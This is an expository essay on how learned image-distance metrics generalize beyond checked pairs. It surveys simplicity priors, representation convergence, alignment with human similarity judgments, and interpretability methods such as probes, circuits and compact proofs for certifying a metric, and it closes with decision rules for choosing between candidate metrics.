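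Suppose that in every checked pair, restorations that damage a face also blur the rest of the picture. A metric that measures only blur then passes all the checks. Blur is a shortcut feature, meaning that it gives the right answers on the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. If the blur metric takes 1,000 bits to describe and a metric that recognizes faces takes 5,000, the simplicity prior favours the blur metric by $2^{4000}$ to 1. Checking a single pair in which everything is sharp but the face has changed would eliminate the blur metric.

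### Behaviour far from the data

Networks also have regular habits when they extrapolate. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line from an input $x$ in a direction $u$ its features eventually follow a fixed formula,

$$\varphi(x+su) = a + s\,b \quad\text{for all large enough } s .$$

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this straight-line behaviour begins soon after the input leaves the training data. A metric that takes the Euclidean distance between features then grows in proportion to $s$, unless $b$ is zero. A metric that first rescales the features to unit length, as LPIPS and LipSim do, levels off because the direction of $a+sb$ approaches that of $b$. The same network can therefore extrapolate differently depending on whether the metric rescales its features. Whether either behaviour is right depends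 on the intended metric. For example, straight-line growth would be wrong for people to whom all differences beyond 10 look equally large.

These facts have limited use for photographs. Pixel values are bounded, so a line can't extend very far. A strange restoration may also lie well inside the range of ordinary pixel values, where the network's function still has many bends.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, studied more realistic unfamiliar inputs, such as corrupted pictures. They found that a network's predictions often drift toward one constant value as the inputs become less like the training data. This can be safe when the network predicts a number, since the constant is often the best guess one can make without seeing the input. It would be bad for a feature map, because if all strange images drifted toward the same features,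 the metric would put them close to each other however different they looked.

### What simplicity cannot recover about people

Even complete knowledge of people's behaviour would not let a simplicity prior find what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that tries to infer a person's reward function $R$, which scores how good each action is in each situation. The person's behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$, where the planner $p$ turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases. The program already knows $\pi$, so it can predict every action. Many combinations of planner and reward still fit, including these:

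- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the best action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the worst action, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Given $\pi$, each of these takes only a few more lines of code, so all three are among the simplest explanations. A realistic explanation would have to include how much each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it therefore needs more code, but they don't prove this, because nobody can define "realistic" precisely. They do show that reversing the sign of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour the same and the length almost the same, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. They conclude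 that the program needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which no observation of behaviour can supply.

Much of this carries over to distances if the intended metric replaces the reward and the judge's process for turning distances into answers replaces the planner. The reversal works too. Suppose no distance $d$ exceeds 10, and define $d'(x,y) = 20 - d(x,y)$ for any two different items. The function $d'$ is also a metric, because no two distances under $d$ add up to more than 20. A judge who always picks the item closer under $d$ gives the same answers as one who always picks the item farther under $d'$.

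Developers rule out $d'$ by assuming that people try to pick the closer item and make random errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model. This normative assumption is very plausible for forced choices between pictures, but less safe when errors are systematic. If hurried judges overlook a changed eye colour, their answers also fit a simpler explanation, that the judges are accurate and their metric ignores eyes. Developers can give the judges more time, but treating the slower answers as correct is also an assumption about people.

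The argument does not apply if the metric only has to predict what judges would say under stated conditions, because then nobody needs to separate the judges' standards from their mistakes. The metric must still generalize from checked pairs to unchecked ones. This problem does not arise for Armstrong and Mindermann's program, which is given all of $\pi$.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

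If networks trained in different ways end up with much the same distances, training must reach only a small part of the consistent set. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging in this way, toward a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and measure what fraction the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard collection agreed more with each other. On pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models.

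Huh and colleagues give reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that can do many tasks. A larger network can also compute more functions, which makes it more likely that the best representation is among them. But they acknowledge that different sensors record different information, so networks trained on data from different sensors may never learn identical representations.

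Later tests found less agreement than the hypothesis suggests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some agreement scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They measured how much agreement chance produces by shuffling the captions among the pictures, then rescaled the scores so that agreement typical of chance counts as zero. One score, CKA, compares all the pairwise similarities in two networks and equals 1 when they match up to scale. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the score based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

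Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement on neighbours. With 1,024 pictures and captions, a vision model and a language model shared, on average, 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items to search, the share fell to 0.8%, while pairs of models of the same type agreed about as well as before. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can match it with a car in the same pose, and the language model with a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

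Shi and colleagues dispute part of both results. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so at least some of the fall comes from using a finer test. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance can remove a trend, because it compares the best-matching layers of each pair of networks. For one family of language models, this kind of correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the same overall distances.

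An example in the same paper shows that two networks can rank all distances in the same order and still assign different values to them. In an idealized model of training on matched pairs, two common training objectives lead to squared distances $D$ and $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a setting of the first objective. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 under the first objective become about 1.26 and 1.73 under the second. A fixed threshold could therefore reject different restorations depending on the objective.

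Agreement about broad categories is of little use to a restorer, because a restoration and its original nearly always belong to the same category. The metric has to get the small differences right, and the evidence of convergence is weakest for those differences.

### From agreement to correctness

Even if all good networks converge, their agreement would support the metric only if they were unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. But networks can agree without having learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The random models' agreement must come from their shared architecture.

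A calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Five metrics each judge which of two restorations is closer to the original, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all five agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of pairs contain something that misleads all of them in the same way. On the other 90% they are all right with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ and all wrong with probability $0.2^5 \approx 0.0003$. Over all pairs, unanimous verdicts are then right with probability

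$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.33}{0.9 \times 0.33 + 0.9 \times 0.0003 + 0.1} \approx 0.75 .$$

With 20 such metrics instead of five, the figure falls to 9%, because 20 independent metrics would rarely all be right at once. Most unanimous verdicts would therefore come from the shared cause.

Real metrics share training photographs, classifiers and architectures, and the adversarial images that fooled several metrics at once confirm that they also share errors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks would be converging on, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the observed agreement may partly reflect chance correlations instead of a shared reality. Even if the networks converged on an accurate model of the world, the intended metric might differ from it, since accuracy about pixels or objects doesn't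 determine how much a lost scar matters.

### Networks that resemble people

Agreement with people is better evidence than agreement among networks. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared the similarities computed by 491 vision models with more than 425,000 judgments from about 1,200 people. All the models had learned from the same labelled photographs. Those that matched people better were more accurate on sketches and paintings of the same objects and on photographs that fool most models, even after a correction for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

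Models that matched people very well or very badly learned new categories from a few examples better than models in between. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from information theory. If a teacher's standard for comparisons differs from the student's half the time, the student learns nothing from the teacher's answers. If the standards differ nine times in ten, the student can reverse every answer and do as well as if they differed one time in ten.

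These results are correlations, so something else about the better models might explain both their resemblance to people and their accuracy. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They retrained vision models to match simulated human similarity judgments and report that the models then did better on a range of new tasks.

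This is the best support for the view that a bias toward human judgments carries over to unfamiliar inputs. But most of the tests score labels, not distances. A network can recognize a sketch of a dog and still place it much too close to a sketch of a wolf. A network that resembles humans is also more likely to be useful for a new task, but the resemblance does not determine how it weighs a difference that none of the human judgments involved.

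### Recovering distances by theorem

Researchers can sometimes prove, under stated assumptions, that every well-trained model gives the same distances. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* for models that generate data from a small set of hidden numbers, called latent variables. Their result doesn't cover the straight-line distance between latent points, which depends on the training run because two models can produce exactly the same data while arranging the latent variables differently.

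Suppose the data lie on a half circle of radius 1. One model may use the angle as its latent variable, which puts the midpoint 1.57 from each end in the latent space. Another may compress one half of that scale and stretch the other, which puts the midpoint 1.18 from one end and 1.96 from the other. But in both models, the path along the half circle from the midpoint to either end has length 1.57. Syrota and colleagues measure distance this way, as the length of the shortest path along the surface that contains the data.

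Their theorem assumes that the models fit the same data distribution exactly, that they trace out the same smooth surface, and that different latent points never produce the same output. They also trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between 100 pairs of test images. The path lengths varied significantly less between models than the straight-line distances did, even for a model of face photographs in which different latent points might produce the same output.

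The theorem guarantees that models agree with each other, but this again doesn't show that they match the intended metric. Syrota and colleagues mention that a function that puts every two distinct points at distance 1 would also be the same in every model, yet useless. What their own distance means depends on how someone chooses to measure very small changes in the data. If a developer uses pixel error, as is common, the length of a path is the sum of small pixel errors along it. The theorem also covers only points on the surface. A ruined restoration that the model would never generate lies off the surface, so its distance from other images is undefined.

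Checking whether a network has recovered the right underlying quantities is also difficult. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual scores on artificial representations for which they knew the answer. When the true quantities were strongly correlated, one score reached 0.97 for a representation that mixed them together. Another score was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of ten quantities.

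They also describe an electric circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. By physical law, the temperature determines the resistance, and the resistance and current determine the voltage, so listing only the temperature and current describes the circuit as well as listing all four quantities. Which list is better depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation. The choice affects distances because a change in temperature counts once in the shorter list, but also appears in the resistance and voltage in the longer one.

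### Measuring a bias on inputs left out of training

Developers can test whether a learner's bias favours the intended metric by hiding a kind of difference that people are able to judge.

1. List many kinds of difference between images, such as colour shifts, moved patterns and altered faces, and draw some of them at random.
2. For each kind drawn, train the metric without any pairs that show it, several times and from different random starts. Do the same with a rival training method that fits the remaining pairs equally well.
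3. Record the distances that all these metrics give to pairs of the hidden kind.
4. Only then ask people to judge those pairs.

If the training runs disagree with each other on the hidden distances, the bias does not determine those distances, and developers learn this before paying any judges. If the runs agree with each other but not with people, the bias selects the wrong distances. If a learner matches people on one hidden kind after another and the rival does not, developers have some reason to trust that learner's bias.

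The number of kinds matters more than the number of pairs. A thousand judgments about colour shift are only one test of whether the bias picks the right weight for an unseen kind. If the method succeeded on all of 30 randomly drawn kinds, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 10% of the kinds on the list. If it succeeded on 24 of the 30, developers could reasonably begin with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour for the next kind drawn from the list. Bayes' rule requires such prior odds, and agreement on checked pairs cannot supply them.

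The UniSim-Bench results were mixed on kinds of similarity that the metrics had not been trained on. Those metrics also started from networks pretrained on huge image collections, which may have included images that differed in these ways. A strict test would have to exclude the held-out kinds from pretraining too.

Success on the hidden kinds would justify trusting the metric on novel inputs of similar kinds, but less so on optimized inputs. Even if the inductive bias is right for 29 kinds out of 30, a restorer trained on the metric may learn to produce the one kind for which the bias is wrong. To support a claim about optimized inputs, developers would have to train restorers on the metrics from step 2 and have people judge the restored images.

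## Whether interpretability can certify a metric on unseen inputs

Every test so far compares a metric's outputs with something else, such as human judgments or a rival metric's outputs. Developers also have the program that computes those outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. If developers could find out what a metric computes, people might be able to judge a description of the computation instead of judging pairs one at a time.

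We can already certify how a metric behaves on unseen inputs when its formula is simple. For example, the formula for GMSD shows that darkening an image evenly does not affect the score, even for images nobody has tested.

Reading a metric's weights shows what distance it assigns to an unseen pair, but not whether that distance is right. The distances $\mathrm{diag}(1,c)$ all pass the blur-only checks, but a developer who opens the weights file and finds $c=100$ knows the distance for every possible pair. People can then consider a single question, whether a colour shift of 1 should count as much as a blur of 10. The developer can't tell from the file, because the value 100 might reflect how much people care about colour or only the starting point of training.

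Deep networks are much harder to read. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network, gives an example of a small network with weights chosen by hand to carry out a known algorithm. When a network learns the same task by training, looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it uses that algorithm. Researchers therefore rely on less direct evidence, which varies in strength.

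| Evidence | What it establishes | Inputs it covers | What must hold for other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations contain information about a feature | Labelled inputs in the test | The network encodes the feature in the same way, and the metric uses it |
| Causal intervention | Changing some activations changes the output as predicted | Inputs in the experiment | The same activations play the same role |
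| Reverse-engineered algorithm | A simpler program gives the same outputs | Inputs on which someone compared the two | Whatever the simpler program leaves out stays unimportant |
| Formal proof | A precisely stated property holds | Every input in a stated region | The proof says nothing outside the region |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a feature of the input from a network's activations. If a probe accurately predicts whether a picture contains a face from an image metric's activations, those activations contain information about faces, but the metric's output may not depend on that information. In LPIPS, for example, a channel that responds strongly to faces has no effect on the distance if its weight is zero.

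Probes are commonly scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model to detect harmful requests kept a similar AUC on two models derived from it. This held in each of four model families, although the direction that encoded harmfulness had rotated by up to 35°. But a decision threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform worse on long inputs and conversations of several turns.

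A probe for damaged faces could likewise learn to detect blur instead of damage, and so miss a sharp picture in which the eyes have changed.

### Interventions that predict unfamiliar behaviour

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information inside the network and observing the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

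In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such interventions to predict when a language model would give correct answers. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier work had proposed at least part of a mechanism. In one task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two bounds, which an algorithm can do by comparing the price with each bound and combining the results. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps.

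1. Using familiar prompts, find the activations that carry an intermediate result of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, and copy those activations into its runs on several familiar prompts.
3. Check how often the altered runs give the output that the algorithm predicts for the copied result. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model answers the new prompt correctly.

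The researchers tested ten changes to the prompts, such as spelling mistakes, distracting text and translation into another language, all chosen because they made the model less accurate. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. In a task about which of two named people receives something, its AUC was 0.997 when the names were in another language, while the model's own confidence reached at most 0.767. When lira signs replaced dollar signs in the price task, the AUC of an ordinary probe on the end of the prompt fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856.

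This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can help predict behaviour off distribution. Developers could use a similar method to flag new pairs on which a metric stops working the way it did on the checked pairs. But the method needs a separate test for every new input, and it ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, without guaranteeing that any of them is. It also depends on knowing the mechanism. On familiar exam questions from many subjects, where Huang and colleagues knew little about the mechanism, interventions predicted correctness no better than the model's confidence did.

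The correct algorithm also stayed the same when the prompts changed, since comparing prices works in lira as well as in dollars. A metric's algorithm, however, may suit the checked pairs but be wrong for new ones. For example, a metric that measures only blur processes a sharp picture with an altered face the same way it processed every checked pair, so counterfactual simulation would find nothing unusual.

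Interventions also require an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers have to translate activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm, and most allow only linear translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without this limit, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some translation matches the two perfectly. On the same task about two named people, the paper reports 100% accuracy on interchange interventions in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but networks seem to encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear translation could miss.

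### Simplified copies that match only on familiar data

Researchers often study a simplified copy of a network to describe the algorithm inside it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such copies behave like the originals on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. These transformers were almost perfect on bracket arrangements missing from the training data, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

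The researchers then simplified the activations that determine which earlier brackets a network attends to, keeping only the directions in which these activations varied most on a sample of training data. With as few as four directions, the simplified copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right, so anyone who relied on the copy would have underestimated the network. A different simplification, which made the network attend to a single earlier bracket, would have led them to overestimate it. That copy matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

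Simplified copies of networks trained to complete Java code also matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about as well on more deeply nested Java. The gap between Java and the other languages was large for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

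A direction in which activations vary little can still matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two directions in which activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless at least four directions were kept.

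The same thing can happen to the metric $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$. Suppose a researcher simplifies it using only images that differ in blur. Colour never varies in these images, so the simplification drops it and leaves $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$. The simplified version gives the same distance as the original for every checked pair. But for two images that differ only by 1 in colour shift, the simplified version gives 0 and the original gives 10. The researcher would report that the metric does not depend on colour, when colour has 100 times the weight of blur in the squared distance.

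### Checking an explanation on samples

Agreement with a metric on observed pairs underdetermines an explanation of that metric, just as agreement with human judgment on observed pairs underdetermines the metric itself. Let $e$ be the explanation, written as a distance function, and $d$ the metric it explains. If we have compared $e$ with $d$ on finitely many pairs, many other explanations fit those pairs equally well, including $e$ with a bump added at an unchecked image. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data.

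Developers have an advantage here because comparing $e$ with $d$ requires no human judgments. If a program compared them on 3 billion random pairs and found no disagreement, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 1 in a billion on the rate of disagreement for pairs from that source. A program could also search for the pair with the largest difference $|e-d|$, and any large difference it found would show that the explanation is wrong there. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, recommends testing explanations on shifted data that break possible shortcuts but preserve the proposed mechanism. These tests are useful, but random pairs cover only their own source, and a search can miss the worst case.

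Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how unreliable sampling can be. They searched image classifiers for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task without the rest. Their program removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit's output stayed close to the full network's. One version checked this on sampled images. The other used a program called a verifier to prove it for every image in a small region around each sample.

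Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the network throughout the region, while all of the verified circuits did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters compared with 16.5 on a standard set of small photographs. But finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes on average, while sampling took a quarter of a second.

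The usual scores for circuits can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size by how faithfully they matched the full network. This score was sometimes higher for the worse circuit of a pair. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those cases lowered performance on new data by an average of 11.75 percentage points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that circuits generalize poorly to adversarial examples and that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether their parts are sufficient and necessary.

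### Several explanations of one network

Even a tiny network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

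As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts come from small networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model or image metric.

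Having more than one explanation for the same behaviour can be harmless. A program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether the inputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, both methods give the same output. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a network's behaviour. They compare this with two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

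Explanations that agree on the checked inputs may nevertheless disagree on others. When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, the formulas

$$|a-b| \qquad\text{and}\qquad a+b-2ab$$

both give XOR. At $a=b=0.5$, the formula on the left gives 0 and the one on the right gives 0.5. A researcher who had checked only the four original inputs might choose the formula on the right, and wrongly predict that the network puts an input at a nonzero distance from itself. A preference for simple explanations may not settle the matter. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation.

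### Shorter proofs from better understanding

A proof can cover every input in a region without checking each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers with different random seeds to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so it is feasible to check them all, measure a model's exact accuracy, and see how far below it a shorter proof's guarantee falls.

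The researchers found that the networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this understanding to prove a minimum accuracy.

| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's workings | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
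| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the small effect of the numbers' order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention grows with the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof saves work because the networks handle a complicated input correctly whenever they handle certain simpler ones correctly. For the input 5, 20, 37, 12, the proof only needs to cover sequences made up of 37 (the largest number), 12 (the last number), and at most one of 5 and 20. This reduces the number of calculations by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

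Gross and colleagues prove that each calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network of this design, so a wrong explanation makes the limit lower but not invalid. In one group of proofs, the limits were closer to the true accuracy for networks that fitted the simplified description better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

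The main obstacle was the small part of each network that the researchers could not explain. A proof has to assume that the errors from this part combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof no longer established any useful accuracy. The networks also had only one layer, whereas an image metric may have many. If the worst case allowed each layer to double an error, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000.

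In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) avoided part of this problem by changing the network. The aim was to verify a circuit that chooses between single and double closing quotation marks in a model about the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Somani removed the model's normalization steps and replaced the circuit's attention components with short programs. The new circuit chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, but there is a known counterexample outside the list. For the closely related task of choosing a closing bracket, an exact circuit needed all 144 of the model's attention components.

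Earlier experiments with a much smaller model showed that a model may not rely on a readable part inserted into it. Somani replaced some attention components with programs and retrained the model, which then did the task well by routing information around the programs. Reading them would have revealed little about how the model worked. In the larger model, Somani prevented such a bypass by letting retraining change only weights that have no effect when the programs are switched off.

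### The argument for certification

Suppose developers want to certify a metric $d$ on a region $R$, such as all pairs of images of a given size. They have an explanation $e$, again written as a distance function, and want to know how far $d$ can be from the intended metric $d^*$. The argument has three premises.

1. The explanation is complete, so it accounts for everything in the program that can affect the distance.
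2. It holds throughout the region, so $|d-e|\le\varepsilon$ for every pair in $R$.
3. People can recognize $e$ as the intended metric, at least closely enough that $|e-d^*|\le\eta$ for every pair in $R$.

Premise 1 is what would justify premise 2 without checking every pair. From premises 2 and 3, it follows that

$$|d-d^*| \;\le\; |d-e|+|e-d^*| \;\le\; \varepsilon+\eta$$

for every pair in the region. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, a restoration at distance 0.05 from its original under the metric is at most 0.35 away under the intended one. It makes no difference whether the restoration is a familiar input, a novel one or the product of a long search, as long as the pair lies in $R$. No earlier test offered such a strong guarantee.

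#### Is the explanation complete?

Some network units may be inactive on every checked input, such as those that create a bump in the metric around an unchecked image. Removing them changes nothing on the checked inputs, so a program that searches for the smallest faithful circuit will leave them out. The resulting explanation matches the network on every checked input but omits the bump.

Developers can still see these units in the weights and bound their effect, because a bump of height $\lVert v\rVert$ changes any distance by at most $\lVert v\rVert$. They can safely ignore a height of 0.01, but a height of 9 means the explanation has missed something important. In a trained network, though, the unexplained part is usually spread over many layers rather than confined to a few identifiable units, so developers face the compounding errors that weakened the compact proofs.

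#### Does it hold throughout the region?

The compact proofs covered every possible input, but only for one-layer networks with a small input space. Hadad and colleagues covered small neighbourhoods of chosen images, but acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models. Somani's guarantee covers 1,280 prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that its method will find the same circuit parts after limited changes to the dataset, but it does not certify how the network will behave on new inputs.

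The region also needs an exact definition. Developers can define the set of all 64 by 64 pixel colour images, but they have no exact definition of the photographs that customers might send. Using all images avoids this problem but makes the proof much harder, because the explanation must hold for television static as well as portraits. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that fully understanding a model might let people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but it also says that detecting failures of generalization is still a significant challenge.

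#### Can people recognize the intended metric?

The researchers could define the correct output exactly for the networks that find the largest number, so a program could check the network against that definition. The intended metric has no such definition, so people would have to read $e$ and judge whether it matches what they meant.

An explanation of the metric may be too long for people to judge. The VGG version of LPIPS has 1,472 channel weights on top of an image classifier with millions of weights. A summary such as "the metric penalizes changes to faces more than changes to the background" would be easy to judge, but it would not give the distance for a particular pair, so nobody could prove that it matches the metric to within $\varepsilon$.

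Labels in an explanation can also hide the underdetermination, because more than one label may fit the observed inputs. Suppose a researcher finds that a unit responds to every face in 10,000 photographs and labels it a face detector. If every skin-coloured oval in those photographs was a face, the unit may detect skin-coloured ovals instead. In that case, someone who relies on the label will expect the wrong distances for drawings of faces or for portraits in unusual light. Proving that the unit detects faces would require an exact definition of a face, and the only available one might be another trained network.

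People can wrongly accept even a short, exact rule as a description of their standard. For example, people who see all differences above 10 as equally large might accept $|x-y|$ until someone shows them a pair that differs by 50. To test whether a rule matches people's standard, developers have to work out what it implies for particular pairs and again ask people to judge them. Knowing the rule helps developers choose revealing pairs, such as those with very large differences, but it does not help when nobody can judge the pair.

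#### Certifying one property at a time

Certification is more realistic for single properties that people can state exactly. For example, developers might require that darkening every pixel by a given visible amount always raises the distance above some threshold. People can judge this requirement without knowing the rest of the intended metric, and a verifier could try to prove it for a whole region of images. GMSD fails it on every image. Such a proof would rule out every candidate that ignores overall brightness, but it would not determine how much a lost scar should count compared with a changed smile.

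## Using a metric while several candidates remain

Developers may finish all these checks with several metrics left and no good reason to prefer one. They can still rely on any decision that is the same under every remaining metric, if the intended metric is among them. For other decisions, they need to collect more human judgments or accept some risk.

### Decisions when a distance is an interval

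Suppose the distance between a restoration and its original could be anywhere from 2 to 8, depending on which remaining metric is used. This is the same range as for the unmeasured distance in the triangle example. The developers release a restoration only if its distance is at or below a threshold.

| Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | Release it, because every metric allows it |
| From 2 up to 8 | Ask people about this pair |
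| Below 2 | Reject it, because every metric forbids it |

With a threshold of 5, people only have to say whether the restoration is closer to the original than a reference copy they have already placed at 5, instead of measuring the distance.

Choosing between two restorations can be safe even when their distance intervals overlap. Suppose one metric assigns restoration A a distance of 2 and restoration B a distance of 6, and another assigns them 8 and 9. A's interval runs from 2 to 8 and B's from 6 to 9, so they overlap, but A is closer under both metrics. Developers should therefore compare A with B under each metric rather than compare their intervals.

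When the intervals are wide, cautious developers can release fewer restorations and have to ask people about more of them. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the midpoints of the intervals are spread evenly between 3 and 13. If every interval is 2 wide, developers can release 10% of restorations, must reject 70% and have to ask people about the other 20%. If every interval is 6 wide, they can release none, must reject half and have to ask about the other half. If people can't judge those pairs, strictly cautious developers must discard every restoration.

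A worst-case rule can also give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose the remaining metrics place the restoration between 2 and 8 from the original, and people have placed an older restoration at 6. The rule keeps the older one because the other could be 2 farther from the original, even though it might be 4 closer. To weigh these outcomes, developers need probabilities for the remaining metrics, which the checks don't provide.

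### Averaging and taking the worst case

Developers can rarely compute the whole interval, but they can train an ensemble (several models trained on the same labels with different random seeds) and treat it as a sample from the consistent set. The sample is approximate because models trained on noisy labels don't fit every check. Its range is also usually too narrow. In the blur-only example, 100 training runs that start from the identity matrix all end with $c=1$, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about colour. If the starting values of $c$ range from 0 to 4, the distances for a colour shift of 1 range from 0 to 2, but $c=100$ fits the checks equally well and gives a distance of 10.

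Suppose five metrics score two restorations as follows.

| | Five distances | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration X | 0.5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4.9 | 6 |
| Restoration Y | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging the candidate metrics' distances selects X because one metric gives it a very small distance, while taking the largest distance selects Y. This worst-case rule prevents an erroneously small distance from deciding the choice, as long as at least one metric doesn't make that error.

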